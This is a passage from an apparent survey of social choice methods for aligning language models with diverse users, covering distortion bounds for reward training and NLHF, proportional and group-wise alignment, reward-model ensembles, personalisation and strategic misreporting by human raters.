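More reliable users make the guarantee worse because a user who hardly ever errs gives the same answer whether the gap is small or large, so the answers no longer show how much the user cares. In the limit of perfectly reliable choices, distortion must grow with the number of responses, even for rules that choose at random, and it is infinite for the Borda count, by classical results in voting theory. But the advantage of less reliable users depends on unlimited data. With $\beta=1$, a gap of 0.1 yields a win rate of only 52.5%, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons to put that rate two standard errors above 50%.

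The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' choices. According to Gölz and colleagues, the top-ranked model could be worse for the average visitor than a lower-ranked one by a factor of about $\beta$.

### The proof with two straight lines

The upper bounds rest on trapping the logistic curve between two straight lines. Between 0 and $\beta$, the curve bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope $\tfrac14$, and above the line joining its values at 0 and $\beta$, which has slope

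$$\ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

If a user prefers $x$ to $y$, the tangent limits how often they choose $x$. If they prefer $y$, the flatter line does. Since $\ell\le\tfrac14$, one inequality covers both cases, and because it is linear in the user's utilities, averaging over users turns it into a statement about average utilities $W$:

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\big(\tfrac14 W(x)-\ell\,W(y)\big).$$

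The NLHF policy does not lose on average to any other policy. If $x$ is the NLHF policy and $y$ is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is therefore at least zero. The best policy's average utility is then at most $1/(4\ell)$ times that of NLHF, which matches the lower bound above once $\ell$ is written out. At $\beta=5$ the slopes are 0.25 and about 0.099, and their ratio is 2.53.

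The Borda count's winner does well against the average sampled response but may still lose to the best one. Because the proof can't compare the winner with the best response directly, it has to go through the average response and use the inequality twice, which produces the square.

### Reward training near a starting model

In practice the policy must also stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues impose this as a hard limit on the KL divergence, show that it is equivalent to a penalty, and compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. NLHF's guarantee holds for any limit and any starting model, but reward training can do exponentially worse as $\beta$ grows.

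Their construction has three responses, and the following numbers fit it with $\beta=5$. For 97% of users, $c$ is worth 1, $a$ is worth 0.2 and $b$ is worth 0. The other 3% value only $b$, at 1. Average utility is 0.97 for $c$, 0.19 for $a$ and 0.03 for $b$. Suppose $c$ appears 150 times as often as $a$ or $b$ in the comparison data, so that $a$ and $b$ are compared almost entirely with $c$. Then $b$ wins 3.6% of its comparisons with $c$, because the 3% who value it almost always choose it, while $a$ wins only 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$.

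This matters only when the policy cannot produce $c$ freely. Suppose the starting model almost never writes $c$ and writes $a$ and $b$ equally often. The KL limit may then let the policy move freely between $a$ and $b$ while keeping $c$ rare. Reward training moves the policy to $b$, which gives users less than a sixth of the utility of $a$. With $\beta=10$, the same construction can make that gap roughly 500-fold. NLHF uses the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$, which $a$ wins 71% of the time. If the developer does not draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the distortion of reward training has no upper limit.

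*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Haghtalab co-wrote, makes this result less alarming by tracing the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. It studies training with clipped rewards, where the developer caps extreme scores before training the policy. In a representative case, the distortion of this method grows like $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ limits how far the distribution of compared responses differs from the starting model's on a logarithmic scale. If the comparisons come from the starting model, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer trains on someone else's dataset, full of responses that the developer's own model would rarely write.

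### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A distortion bound describes a single worst-case population, constructed to make the data as uninformative as possible. In the lower-bound construction, every comparison is an exact tie. Real data contain clear winners, for which the straight-line inequality gives stronger guarantees. With $\beta=5$, if one response beats another 80% of the time and the loser's average utility is below about 0.39, the winner's average utility is at least as high as the loser's.

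NLHF has a lower distortion than reward training, which means that its worst case is better. On a given population, either method could still produce higher welfare, and the theory gives no estimate of how often each would. Distortion is also a ratio, so it depends on which level of utility counts as zero. If every user valued every response at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, no method could have a distortion above 2, however large $\beta$ was.

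The assumption that all users share one $\beta$ is harder to accept. A careful user with $\beta=15$ and a gap of 0.2 picks their favourite 95% of the time, just as often as a user with $\beta=5$ and a gap of 0.6. A method that treats consistency as strength of feeling will infer the same gap for both, which overstates the careful user's stake threefold relative to the other's. Annotators who take their time or know the subject could then count for more than those who care more.

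### Asking more informative questions

The lower bound assumes one comparison per user and no structure in their utilities. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second assumption with the assumption that each user's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, $\theta\cdot x_y$, where the user's weight vector $\theta$ has length 1. It also assumes that, for any direction $q$, the developer can find a pair of responses whose features differ in that direction.

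Under these conditions, one comparison per user is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. If a user is asked about randomly chosen directions, the average of those they say yes to points along their $\theta$, by symmetry. Pooling one answer from each of many users therefore gives the average weight vector $\bar\theta$, up to a known constant, and the average utility of any response $y$ is $\bar\theta\cdot x_y$.

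This does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because fixing the length of $\theta$ also fixes how strongly each user feels overall. A user who cares little about one feature must care more about another, and the developer can ask about that one too. This rules out the majority in the lower-bound construction, who care little about anything. It is hard to check whether real users fit this assumption, and an embedding would need realistic pairs of responses in every direction.

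Even so, one comparison per user does not show how unequally a response treats people. Suppose that in one population, half of users want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, users are evenly split over length and nobody cares about formality. If every user answers only once, every question divides both populations evenly. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per user are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. In this example, two questions about formality, on different prompts, distinguish the populations because each user's answers match in the first and are unrelated in the second.

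A single graded question also works. If the developer asks users whether they *strongly* prefer a very formal answer to a very informal one, half of the first population will say yes and nobody in the second will. Many preference datasets already record strength this way. The theorem makes the demanding assumption that "strongly" marks the same gap in utility for everyone.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, replace pairs of responses with triples. They assume linear rewards and use an existing theorem from econometrics to show that the distribution of users' weights is identifiable if each user picks the best of three responses just once and the responses vary enough. The distribution is not identifiable from pairs. In the example of summaries, medium length narrowly beats both short and long in pairs.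 If users chose the best of all three, only 22% would pick medium, against 39% each for short and long, so the developer would see that medium is few people's favourite. Chidambaram and colleagues also report that training on such choices worked better than training on pairs.

In this literature, "ternary" can also mean a comparison of two responses that allows "about equal" as a third answer. *TODO* extends the Bradley–Terry model and DPO to such ties. Allowing ties could help with the population of 32% and 68%, where the larger group might well call the responses equal. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as an identification problem, since observed disagreement may come from lasting differences between users or from answers that a forced choice hides.

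Response times are another possible signal. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, so the 32% should answer faster than the 68%. Response times are easy to record, but they also depend on reading speed, distraction and the length of the chatbot's answers, which could easily hide the effect of preference.

Collecting more comparisons from each user helps only if the method uses the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that even when each user makes many comparisons, their lower bound still applies to any method that gives a *Condorcet loser* (a response that loses to every other by majority) no more than an equal share of the probability. These methods include the Borda count and NLHF. In the worst case, the response with the highest average utility is a Condorcet loser that a few users love and the rest slightly dislike. To find it, a method must estimate how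 strongly users feel and use that estimate to overrule the majority in every comparison.

### Using group membership

Developers can also get past the bound by giving different users different policies. Chatbots with user accounts already hold settings, instructions and stored memories. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use such information to place users in groups that the developer names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each. Overlapping groups are harder, because a user who is both a parent and a coffee expert can receive only one policy. Treating every combination as its own group would turn ten groups into as many as 1,024, most with very little data.

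Their algorithm, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), keeps one policy and one weight for each group. It handles users one at a time:

1. Mix the policies of all the groups the user belongs to, according to their weights.
2. Draw one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask the user to choose.
3. Use the choice to estimate how each response would do against the mixture.
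4. In each of the user's groups, shift the policy towards responses that did well, within the KL limit, and raise the group's weight if its policy did better than the mixture.

The finished policy averages the mixtures from all rounds, so what a new user gets depends on their groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no single fixed policy has a noticeable advantage over it within any group. Applying the straight-line inequality inside each group then gives every group the same distortion bound that NLHF gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

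It can fall below 1 because the benchmark is the best *fixed* policy for the group. If half of users value only $a$ and half only $b$, any fixed policy yields an average of 0.5, while a policy that chooses based on which half a user belongs to yields 1. When membership is unrelated to preferences, the earlier lower bound applies again.

The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. The constants are large, so with about 3,000 users, four responses and six groups, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that no fixed policy beats GLHF by an average of more than about 0.85 over the whole population. The maximum possible margin is 1.

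Performance in experiments was much better than that. The main one used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from a public tasting. Brodkey and colleagues treated the ratings as utilities, gave each method one simulated choice per person, and measured distortion on people left out of training. Besides the whole population, there were groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table gives the average distortion of whichever group fared worst:

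| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| NLHF | 1.28 |

The gap between the two versions of GLHF shows that the improvement comes from knowing the groups. But serving coffee at random did nearly as well as GLHF and clearly better than NLHF. Compared with random coffee, both methods that don't use groups raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so distortion measured over the whole population can hide such losses.

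These simulated users always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite. With $\beta=4$ the results were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. The researchers picked the groups after seeing some of the ratings and included groups whose tastes differed from the average, so other groupings may benefit less. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen types of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF scored 1.07, NLHF 1.36 and a random answer 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

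Both experiments used a single prompt and a handful of fixed responses. A chatbot would need to apply what it learned to new prompts and to responses nobody has compared, which GLHF does not attempt. Perhaps some questions, such as why the sky is blue, should not get different answers for different groups. Shirali and colleagues prefer one policy for everyone where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

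## Representing several groups in proportion

Most of the rules covered so far choose a single answer when a majority prefers it. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. NLHF without a KL penalty would recommend the minimum wage every time. Maximin over groups would protect the other three views, regardless of how many people hold each. Proportional methods give each view influence in proportion to its support.

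### Estimating support from pairwise choices

The simplest proportional rule draws a user at random and gives that user's favourite response. Voting theorists call it *random dictatorship*. It requires users' first choices, which pairwise data do not determine. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, show this with two populations that rank six language models, *a* to *f*:

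- In the split population, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse.
- In the mixed population, 50% put *a* first, 30% put *b* first and 20% put *c* first. Everyone ranks *f* fourth.

The remaining places in the mixed population are arranged so that both populations produce the same pairwise data. For any two models, 60% of users prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. A developer who sees only these percentages cannot tell whether *f* is the favourite of 40% of users or of nobody.

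Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use pairwise data to set an upper limit on each group's size. Let $w_k$ be the share of users whose favourite is $y_k$. All of them prefer $y_k$ to every rival, so $w_k$ cannot exceed the share that prefers $y_k$ to its strongest rival:

$$w_k\le u_k=\min_{y\ne y_k}P(y_k\succ y).$$

Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit, $\pi(y_k)=u_k/\sum_j u_j$.

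In the three-response cycle used earlier to explain maximal lotteries, the policy reproduces the true shares exactly. The limits there are 40%, 35% and 25%, and because they add up to 100%, they must equal the true shares. The maximal lottery for the same users was 50%, 20% and 30%. With the six models, the limits are much looser, at 60% for *a* and 40% for each of the others, and the policy selects *a* 23% of the time and each other model 15%. In the split population, the users who favour *f* get well under half of their proportional share, while four models that nobody ranks first get 62% between them.

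Kim and colleagues define *population-proportional alignment* as a guarantee that $\pi(y_k)\ge\alpha w_k$ for every response. Their policy achieves this with $\alpha=1/\sum_j u_j$, which the developer can calculate from the data. For the six models, it is 0.38. They also prove that with $M$ responses, no method using only pairwise data can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population, so the worst-case guarantee shrinks toward zero as the number of responses grows. The policy also meets three other conditions. Moving a response up in users' rankings never lowers its probability. A response that everyone ranks below the same alternative never appears. A group with share $w$ cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting, though this limit is still 60% for a group of 20%.

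Kim and colleagues assume that users answer according to fixed rankings. Random errors in those answers would raise the limits of poor responses. Suppose all users agree on the best of 100 responses but choose it over each of the others only 90% of the time. The best response then has a limit of 90% and every other response has a limit of 10%, so the policy gives the best response only about 8% of the time.

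### Proportionality against majority rule

A rule that always gives the Condorcet winner cannot be proportional. If users split 51 to 49 between two responses, the Condorcet winner must appear every time, but proportionality requires the other response to appear sometimes. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable compromise,

$$\pi(y_k)\;\propto\;u_k\,e^{\lambda u_k},$$

where $\lambda=0$ gives the proportional policy and a very large $\lambda$ gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. (They write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) In the 51–49 case, the majority's response appears 51% of the time at $\lambda=0$ and 88% at $\lambda=100$. A larger $\lambda$ also suppresses noise. With $\lambda=10$, the best response in the example of 100 responses appears more than 99% of the time. But the same setting gives a 30% minority its preferred response less than 1% of the time when there are only two responses.

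They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The language-model tests used simulated users, who either ranked ten colours or preferred answers with a particular level of expertise or style. The last column gives the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its supporters' share, where 1 is perfect proportionality:

| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
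|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional ($\lambda=0$) | 60% | 0.49 |
| Films | Reward training | 78% | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 77% | 0 |
| Colours | Proportional ($\lambda=0$) | 62% | 0.09 |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional ($\lambda=0$) | 76% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional ($\lambda=0$) | 84% | 0.50 |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |

Win rates are measured against a randomly chosen film or against the language model before training. Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 percentage points for films and 24 for colours. Kim and colleagues consider the limits on group size for the films, which averaged 19%, meaningfully tight, but with 20 films the true shares must average 5%. On expertise, the proportional method was hardly more proportional than DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak trade-off in the last two tests to errors by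 GPT-4.1, which sorted the trained model's answers into groups.

### A small set of reward models

Instead of one policy that varies its answers, a developer can train several reward models and a policy for each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want this *ensemble* to divide over each pair of responses as users do. If reward model $r_j$ has weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1, the share of the ensemble that prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

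$$\hat P(y\succ y')=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if the squared gap between $\hat P$ and the population preference $P$ averages at most $\varepsilon$ over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. The developer needs the vote on each pair but not the identity of the voters.

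Two reward models are enough to match every comparison in the split population exactly. One has weight 0.6 and ranks the six models alphabetically, and the other has weight 0.4 and ranks them in reverse. The same two also match the mixed population exactly, even though the second ranks *f* first and every user in that population ranks it fourth. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs does not ensure that the right share of reward models puts each response first. Fixing this would take richer data, such as rankings or choices of the best of several responses.

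Halpern and colleagues prove that, however many users there are, some ensemble of order $1/\varepsilon$ reward models has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. This follows from a sampling argument. If the developer could copy the reward functions of $k$ randomly drawn users, the share of them preferring $y$ would have variance $P(1-P)/k$. The average squared error would therefore be at most $1/(4k)$, and at least one set of $k$ users must do no worse than average. With 25 reward models, the error is at most 0.01. But developers do not observe anyone's complete reward function, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known population preferences, as they also prove, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

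An error of 0.01 is also less impressive than it looks, because a single reward model that always matches a 90% majority achieves it. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with users, with a limited increase in calibration error. This is meant to guard against extreme views, but it could also remove the reward model of an ordinary minority. If 10% of users disagree with everyone else on every pair, their reward model disagrees with a randomly drawn user 90% of the time, nine times as often as the majority's.

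Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, refitting the weights after each addition. In their experiments, they trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. On prompts left out of training, an ensemble of two to four reward models was enough to bring calibration error below the minimum possible for a single reward model that predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. Improvement levelled off at about six models.

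This benchmark is easy to beat when users are closely divided. Two opposite reward models with equal weights, which predict an even split on everything, beat it whenever the average majority is below 75%. That average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating the benchmark there is weak evidence that the ensemble learned anyone's views. The results on PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries are more informative, because the average majorities were 76% and 84%. PersonalLLM's votes come from scoring models, though, so the summaries are the best evidence about people. The reward models in the ensemble were also most alike on that dataset.

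### Compressing many rankings into few

Calibration allows errors on individual pairs as long as the average is small. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask for guarantees that hold without exception. They start with $n$ users' rankings and look for $k$ rankings to represent them, so each output ranking stands for $n/k$ users. They define three conditions, which apply for every whole number $t$ up to $k$:

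- *Positional proportionality*: if at least $tn/k$ users place a response among their top $\ell$, at least $t$ output rankings do so too.
- *Pairwise proportionality*: if at least $tn/k$ users prefer one response to another, at least $t$ output rankings agree.
- *Proportionality for solid coalitions*: if at least $tn/k$ users rank the same set of responses above all others, in any order, at least $t$ output rankings put that set on top.

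Suppose two users rank three responses A, B, C, a third ranks them B, C, A and a fourth C, A, B. A developer who wants two output rankings could choose any of these pairs:

| Output rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B and C, B, A | Yes | No | No |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | No | Yes | No |
| A, B, C and B, A, C | No | No | Yes |
| A, B, C and C, A, B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

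The second pair, for example, fails positional proportionality because half the users put A first and neither output ranking does.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can always achieve either positional proportionality or proportionality for solid coalitions, and they give an efficient algorithm for each. For solid coalitions, they treat a ranking as a path that adds one response at a time. Sending $k/n$ units of flow along every user's path gives each coalition its exact share. A standard theorem about networks then guarantees that there are $k$ whole paths that give each coalition at least its share rounded down.

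Pairwise proportionality cannot always be achieved: for any number of output rankings $k \geq 2$ and any number of users $n \geq k+2$, there are user rankings for which no set of $k$ outputs satisfies it. With four users and two output rankings, a preference that all users share must appear in both outputs, and one that half of them share must appear in at least one. The proof uses 24 responses, arranged so that these preferences form several cycles. Any ranking that respects the unanimous preferences leaves out every half-supported preference in at least one cycle. The other ranking would then have to contain that entire cycle, which is impossible.

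Such cases may be rare. An exhaustive search with four users and two output rankings found none with seven responses or fewer. All three conditions can be met together when responses lie on a line, such as from short to long, and each user likes responses less the further they are from a favourite point. Relaxing the pairwise condition too far makes it meaningless. If a preference needs twice as much support before an output ranking must include it, any ranking and its reverse satisfy the condition, whatever users think. Halpern and colleagues leave open how to handle users who rank only a few responses, and how to turn the output rankings into reward functions that a model can learn.

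### Leaderboards that leave a minority unserved

The LMArena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, would rank the models in the order *a* to *f* for both the split and the mixed population. If each user tries the top three to find one they like, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the split population see only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues want a leaderboard to be *locally stable*, which means that for every $k$, at most $1/k$ of users prefer any given model outside the top $k$ to all of the top $k$. The top three fail this in the split population, because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them and the limit is 33%. Replacing *c* with *f* makes the top three meet the condition. Telling the two populations apart requires several comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to $k$. Their algorithm picks a few models that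 suit many users, sets those users aside, and repeats this for the rest.

The algorithm has a weak guarantee. For a list of $k$ models, the share of users who prefer a model outside the list can be at most slightly more than $16/k$, which is no limit at all for lists of 16 or fewer. Extending the guarantee to a full ranking makes the limit at least four times looser. The method did much better in a simulation with 20 models and users based on LMArena's 20 largest prompt categories. Its rankings were always stable, while the Bradley–Terry ranking violated stability at the top four and top five when users within a category had similar preferences. But the simulated users differ mainly in what they ask about, so the experiment does not show how well the rankings would serve people who disagree about the same prompt. The algorithm also chooses which models to compare as it runs, so it cannot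 use LMArena's existing data.

### Showing, sampling or routing

An ensemble also needs a way to decide what to show the user. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. Under *Overton pluralism*, the system presents all three positions, which an ensemble can do by showing an answer from every policy. Under *steerable pluralism*, the system answers from a perspective the user specifies, which an ensemble can do by routing the user to a matching policy. Under *distributional pluralism*, the system gives each answer as often as residents support it, which an ensemble can do by sampling a policy according to its weight.

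Sampling gives every view some chance of appearing, but fewer users get the answer they prefer. In the example, a random resident receives their own view with probability $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=38\%$, compared with 50% if the system always recommends a broad expansion. As with a maximal lottery, this drawback matters less for story ideas than for advice people act on.

Matching overall shares can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall population perfectly. Representativeness also depends on how one person's opinions fit together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on demographic groups with one prompted to play them. The fine-tuned model matched the groups' answers to individual survey questions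 more closely, but it reproduced the correlations between questions less accurately. An ensemble might preserve these correlations better if the system keeps the same policy for a whole conversation.

Showing several answers avoids choosing for the user, but space is limited. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study a system that simulates many people's views and selects a few for each prompt. With 1,000 simulated people and ten places, each person has a budget of 1 and each place costs 100. People can at first approve only the responses they value most, and the rule then gradually lets them approve responses they value less. Whenever a response's supporters have 100 left between them, they spend it and the response joins the list. A bloc of 600 people can therefore fill six places and a bloc of 400 can fill four. Six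 versions of one view would make a tedious list, so the method suits a system that merges the selected views into one answer, which Kraiczy and colleagues leave for later work.

On political questions and requests for personal advice, the method met its proportionality condition more often than clustering or random selection. But Kraiczy and colleagues measured this against the simulated people, who may not resemble the groups they represent. *DOCKET* (2026) tested models on public comments about proposed US regulations. The comments models wrote in a group's voice matched that group's real claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance, hardly better than the 1.03 to 1.07 for other groups. Merging the views can again leave out minorities, since research cited by *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) finds that model-written summaries under-represent them.

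### A learned variable for each user

Routing becomes personalisation when the system infers what each user wants from their past choices. Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too much data, so most methods share one model and learn a short description of each user. Variational preference learning, as *EpiPersona* (2026) describes it, compresses a user's history into a probability distribution over a hidden variable, which also records how uncertain the description is. LoRe, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses to build a jury of personalised reward models, learns $K$ shared reward functions $V_1,\dots,V_K$ and gives user $i$ the reward

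$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}V_k(x,y),$$

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A new user then requires only $K-1$ new numbers. One consequence is that a user who wants the opposite of what every shared function rewards has no suitable weights, which is most likely to affect people with unusual views.

The developer can then train a small add-on to the language model for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also lists a cheaper option, in which one shared policy writes several candidate responses and the user's reward model picks the best.

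Even a short description is difficult to learn from a few choices. If a user picks the briefer answer in three of four comparisons, the system might infer a taste for brevity, but random choices would produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time. *PEBS* (2026) recommends *partial pooling*, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the average, most strongly for raters with little data. This reduces errors, but new users with unusual preferences initially get estimates close to the average. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that tying each member of an ensemble to one annotator helped on datasets where every annotator had labelled many items. It did worse on a dataset that spread its labels unevenly over 670 annotators, and on one with only three annotators.

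More data would not remove the other objections. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. A user who prefers answers that agree with them will train the system to agree, and the better it predicts their choices, the less often they will see a good counterargument. This is one reason the work on pairwise calibration uses small ensembles.

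Some questions also need the same rule for everyone. A personalised reward reflects only the user's wishes, so it gives no weight to the interests of someone the user wants help harassing. A developer could set shared rules for safety and factual accuracy and personalise the rest, but people will disagree about which questions need shared rules, and that decision has to be the same for all of them.

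## Users who report strategically

Most of the guarantees so far assume that users report their preferences honestly, apart from random errors. But when users who disagree share one model, a user can sometimes get a model that suits them better by choosing a response they like less.

### How a false report can pay

In the earlier example with five people and three colours, three people put blue first, but red won 7 comparisons to blue's 6 and so got the highest reward. Suppose two of those three now choose green over red whenever they see that pair, although they prefer red. Red then wins only 5 comparisons, blue still wins 6 and green wins 4, so blue gets the highest reward. Voting theorists call this tactic *burying*.

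Burying can backfire if many users try it. Suppose 48 users rank three responses A, B, C, another 48 rank them B, A, C, and 4 rank them C, A, B. If all report honestly, A beats B by 52 to 48, and C wins only 4% of its comparisons. If both large groups rank their favorite's main rival below C, then C beats each of the others by 52 to 48. The Borda count, training on majority labels and NLHF would all select C, the response that 96 of the 100 users like least.

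Under a welfare function, users can gain by exaggerating. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two users and two responses:

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| User 1's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| User 2's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| User 1's false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

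By claiming that $a$ is worthless, user 1 gets $b$ and gains 0.25, while user 2 loses 0.5. The same lie works against maximin if user 2 values $b$ at 0.375, because user 1 then appears to be worse off than user 2 under $a$. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest user drives average utility almost to zero. This case requires everyone else to have mild preferences, so that the dishonest user can outweigh them all by claiming the strongest preference allowed.

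Users who only choose between pairs of responses can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently. In the earlier example with $\beta=5$, NLHF chose $y$ because the 51 users who slightly preferred $x$ picked it only 62% of the time. If they picked it every time, $x$ would win 51.5% of comparisons and NLHF would choose $x$, which would cut average utility by more than half. Picking $x$ every time is arguably not dishonest, since the instructions ask users to pick the response they prefer.

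### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable voting rule can prevent all manipulation. Their theorem covers rules that accept every combination of rankings, always pick a single winner, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

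Language-model training easily meets the condition of at least three alternatives, but it may not meet the condition that voters can hold any ranking. If users care only about length, for instance, nobody will like both very short and very long answers but dislike medium ones. The more features users care about, the more rankings become possible. A policy also gives a distribution over responses rather than a single winner, although strong optimisation brings it close to a single winner. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, showing that if no voter can gain by misreporting, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter alone or chooses between two fixed alternatives.

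The theorem shows that, for some combination of preferences, a user can get a result they prefer by lying, but not how often this is possible or whether the user could find such a lie without knowing how others will answer.

A method is *strategyproof* if no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that, with $k$ users, every strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. Suppose each of ten users has a different favourite, worth 1 to that user and nothing to the rest, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99. Picking a random user's favourite gives an average of 0.1. A method that favoured compromises would select the second choice, but it would give each user a reason to deny liking it.

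### Taking the median

One way around the theorem is to limit the preferences users can have. Suppose five users want answers of 50, 80, 100, 200 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal. If the developer uses the average, 166 words, the user who wants 400 can raise it to 400 by asking for 1,570. If the developer uses the median, 100 words, this user cannot raise it by asking for more, and asking for fewer than 100 would lower it.

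Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has four steps:

1. Estimate each user's weights from that user's choices by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a set of weights that are plausible given the data.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across users, for every combination of plausible weights.
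4. Choose the policy with the best average reward under the least favourable of these medians.

The method requires the developer to be able to adjust each feature independently, for example to add humour without changing length or safety. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, and exaggeration cannot change that. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, a user's gain from lying is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

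$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per user and $\kappa_i$ is larger when user $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. With 768 features and 50 comparisons per user, the square root is already about 4, so the guarantee would mean little for a typical preference dataset.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the loss of average utility by two terms. One shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$, apart from logarithmic factors, as the number of users grows. The other grows like $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so adding users without collecting more comparisons from each can weaken the guarantee. The first term relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the average as users are added, which holds for symmetric preferences but not for lopsided ones. If 60% of users give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −5, the median stays at 1 and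 the average at −1.4, however many users there are. The method would maximise a feature that it should minimise. The main text contains no experiments.

### Paying for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses money instead. In its "RLHF Game", several groups share the cost of fine-tuning one model, as hospitals in the same city might. Each group submits a reward model and the number of people in the group. The provider trains the policy that maximises total reward across all members, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

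Suppose training leaves every response with a nonzero probability and groups make no payments. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that values every response above zero, but not all equally, can then always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others.

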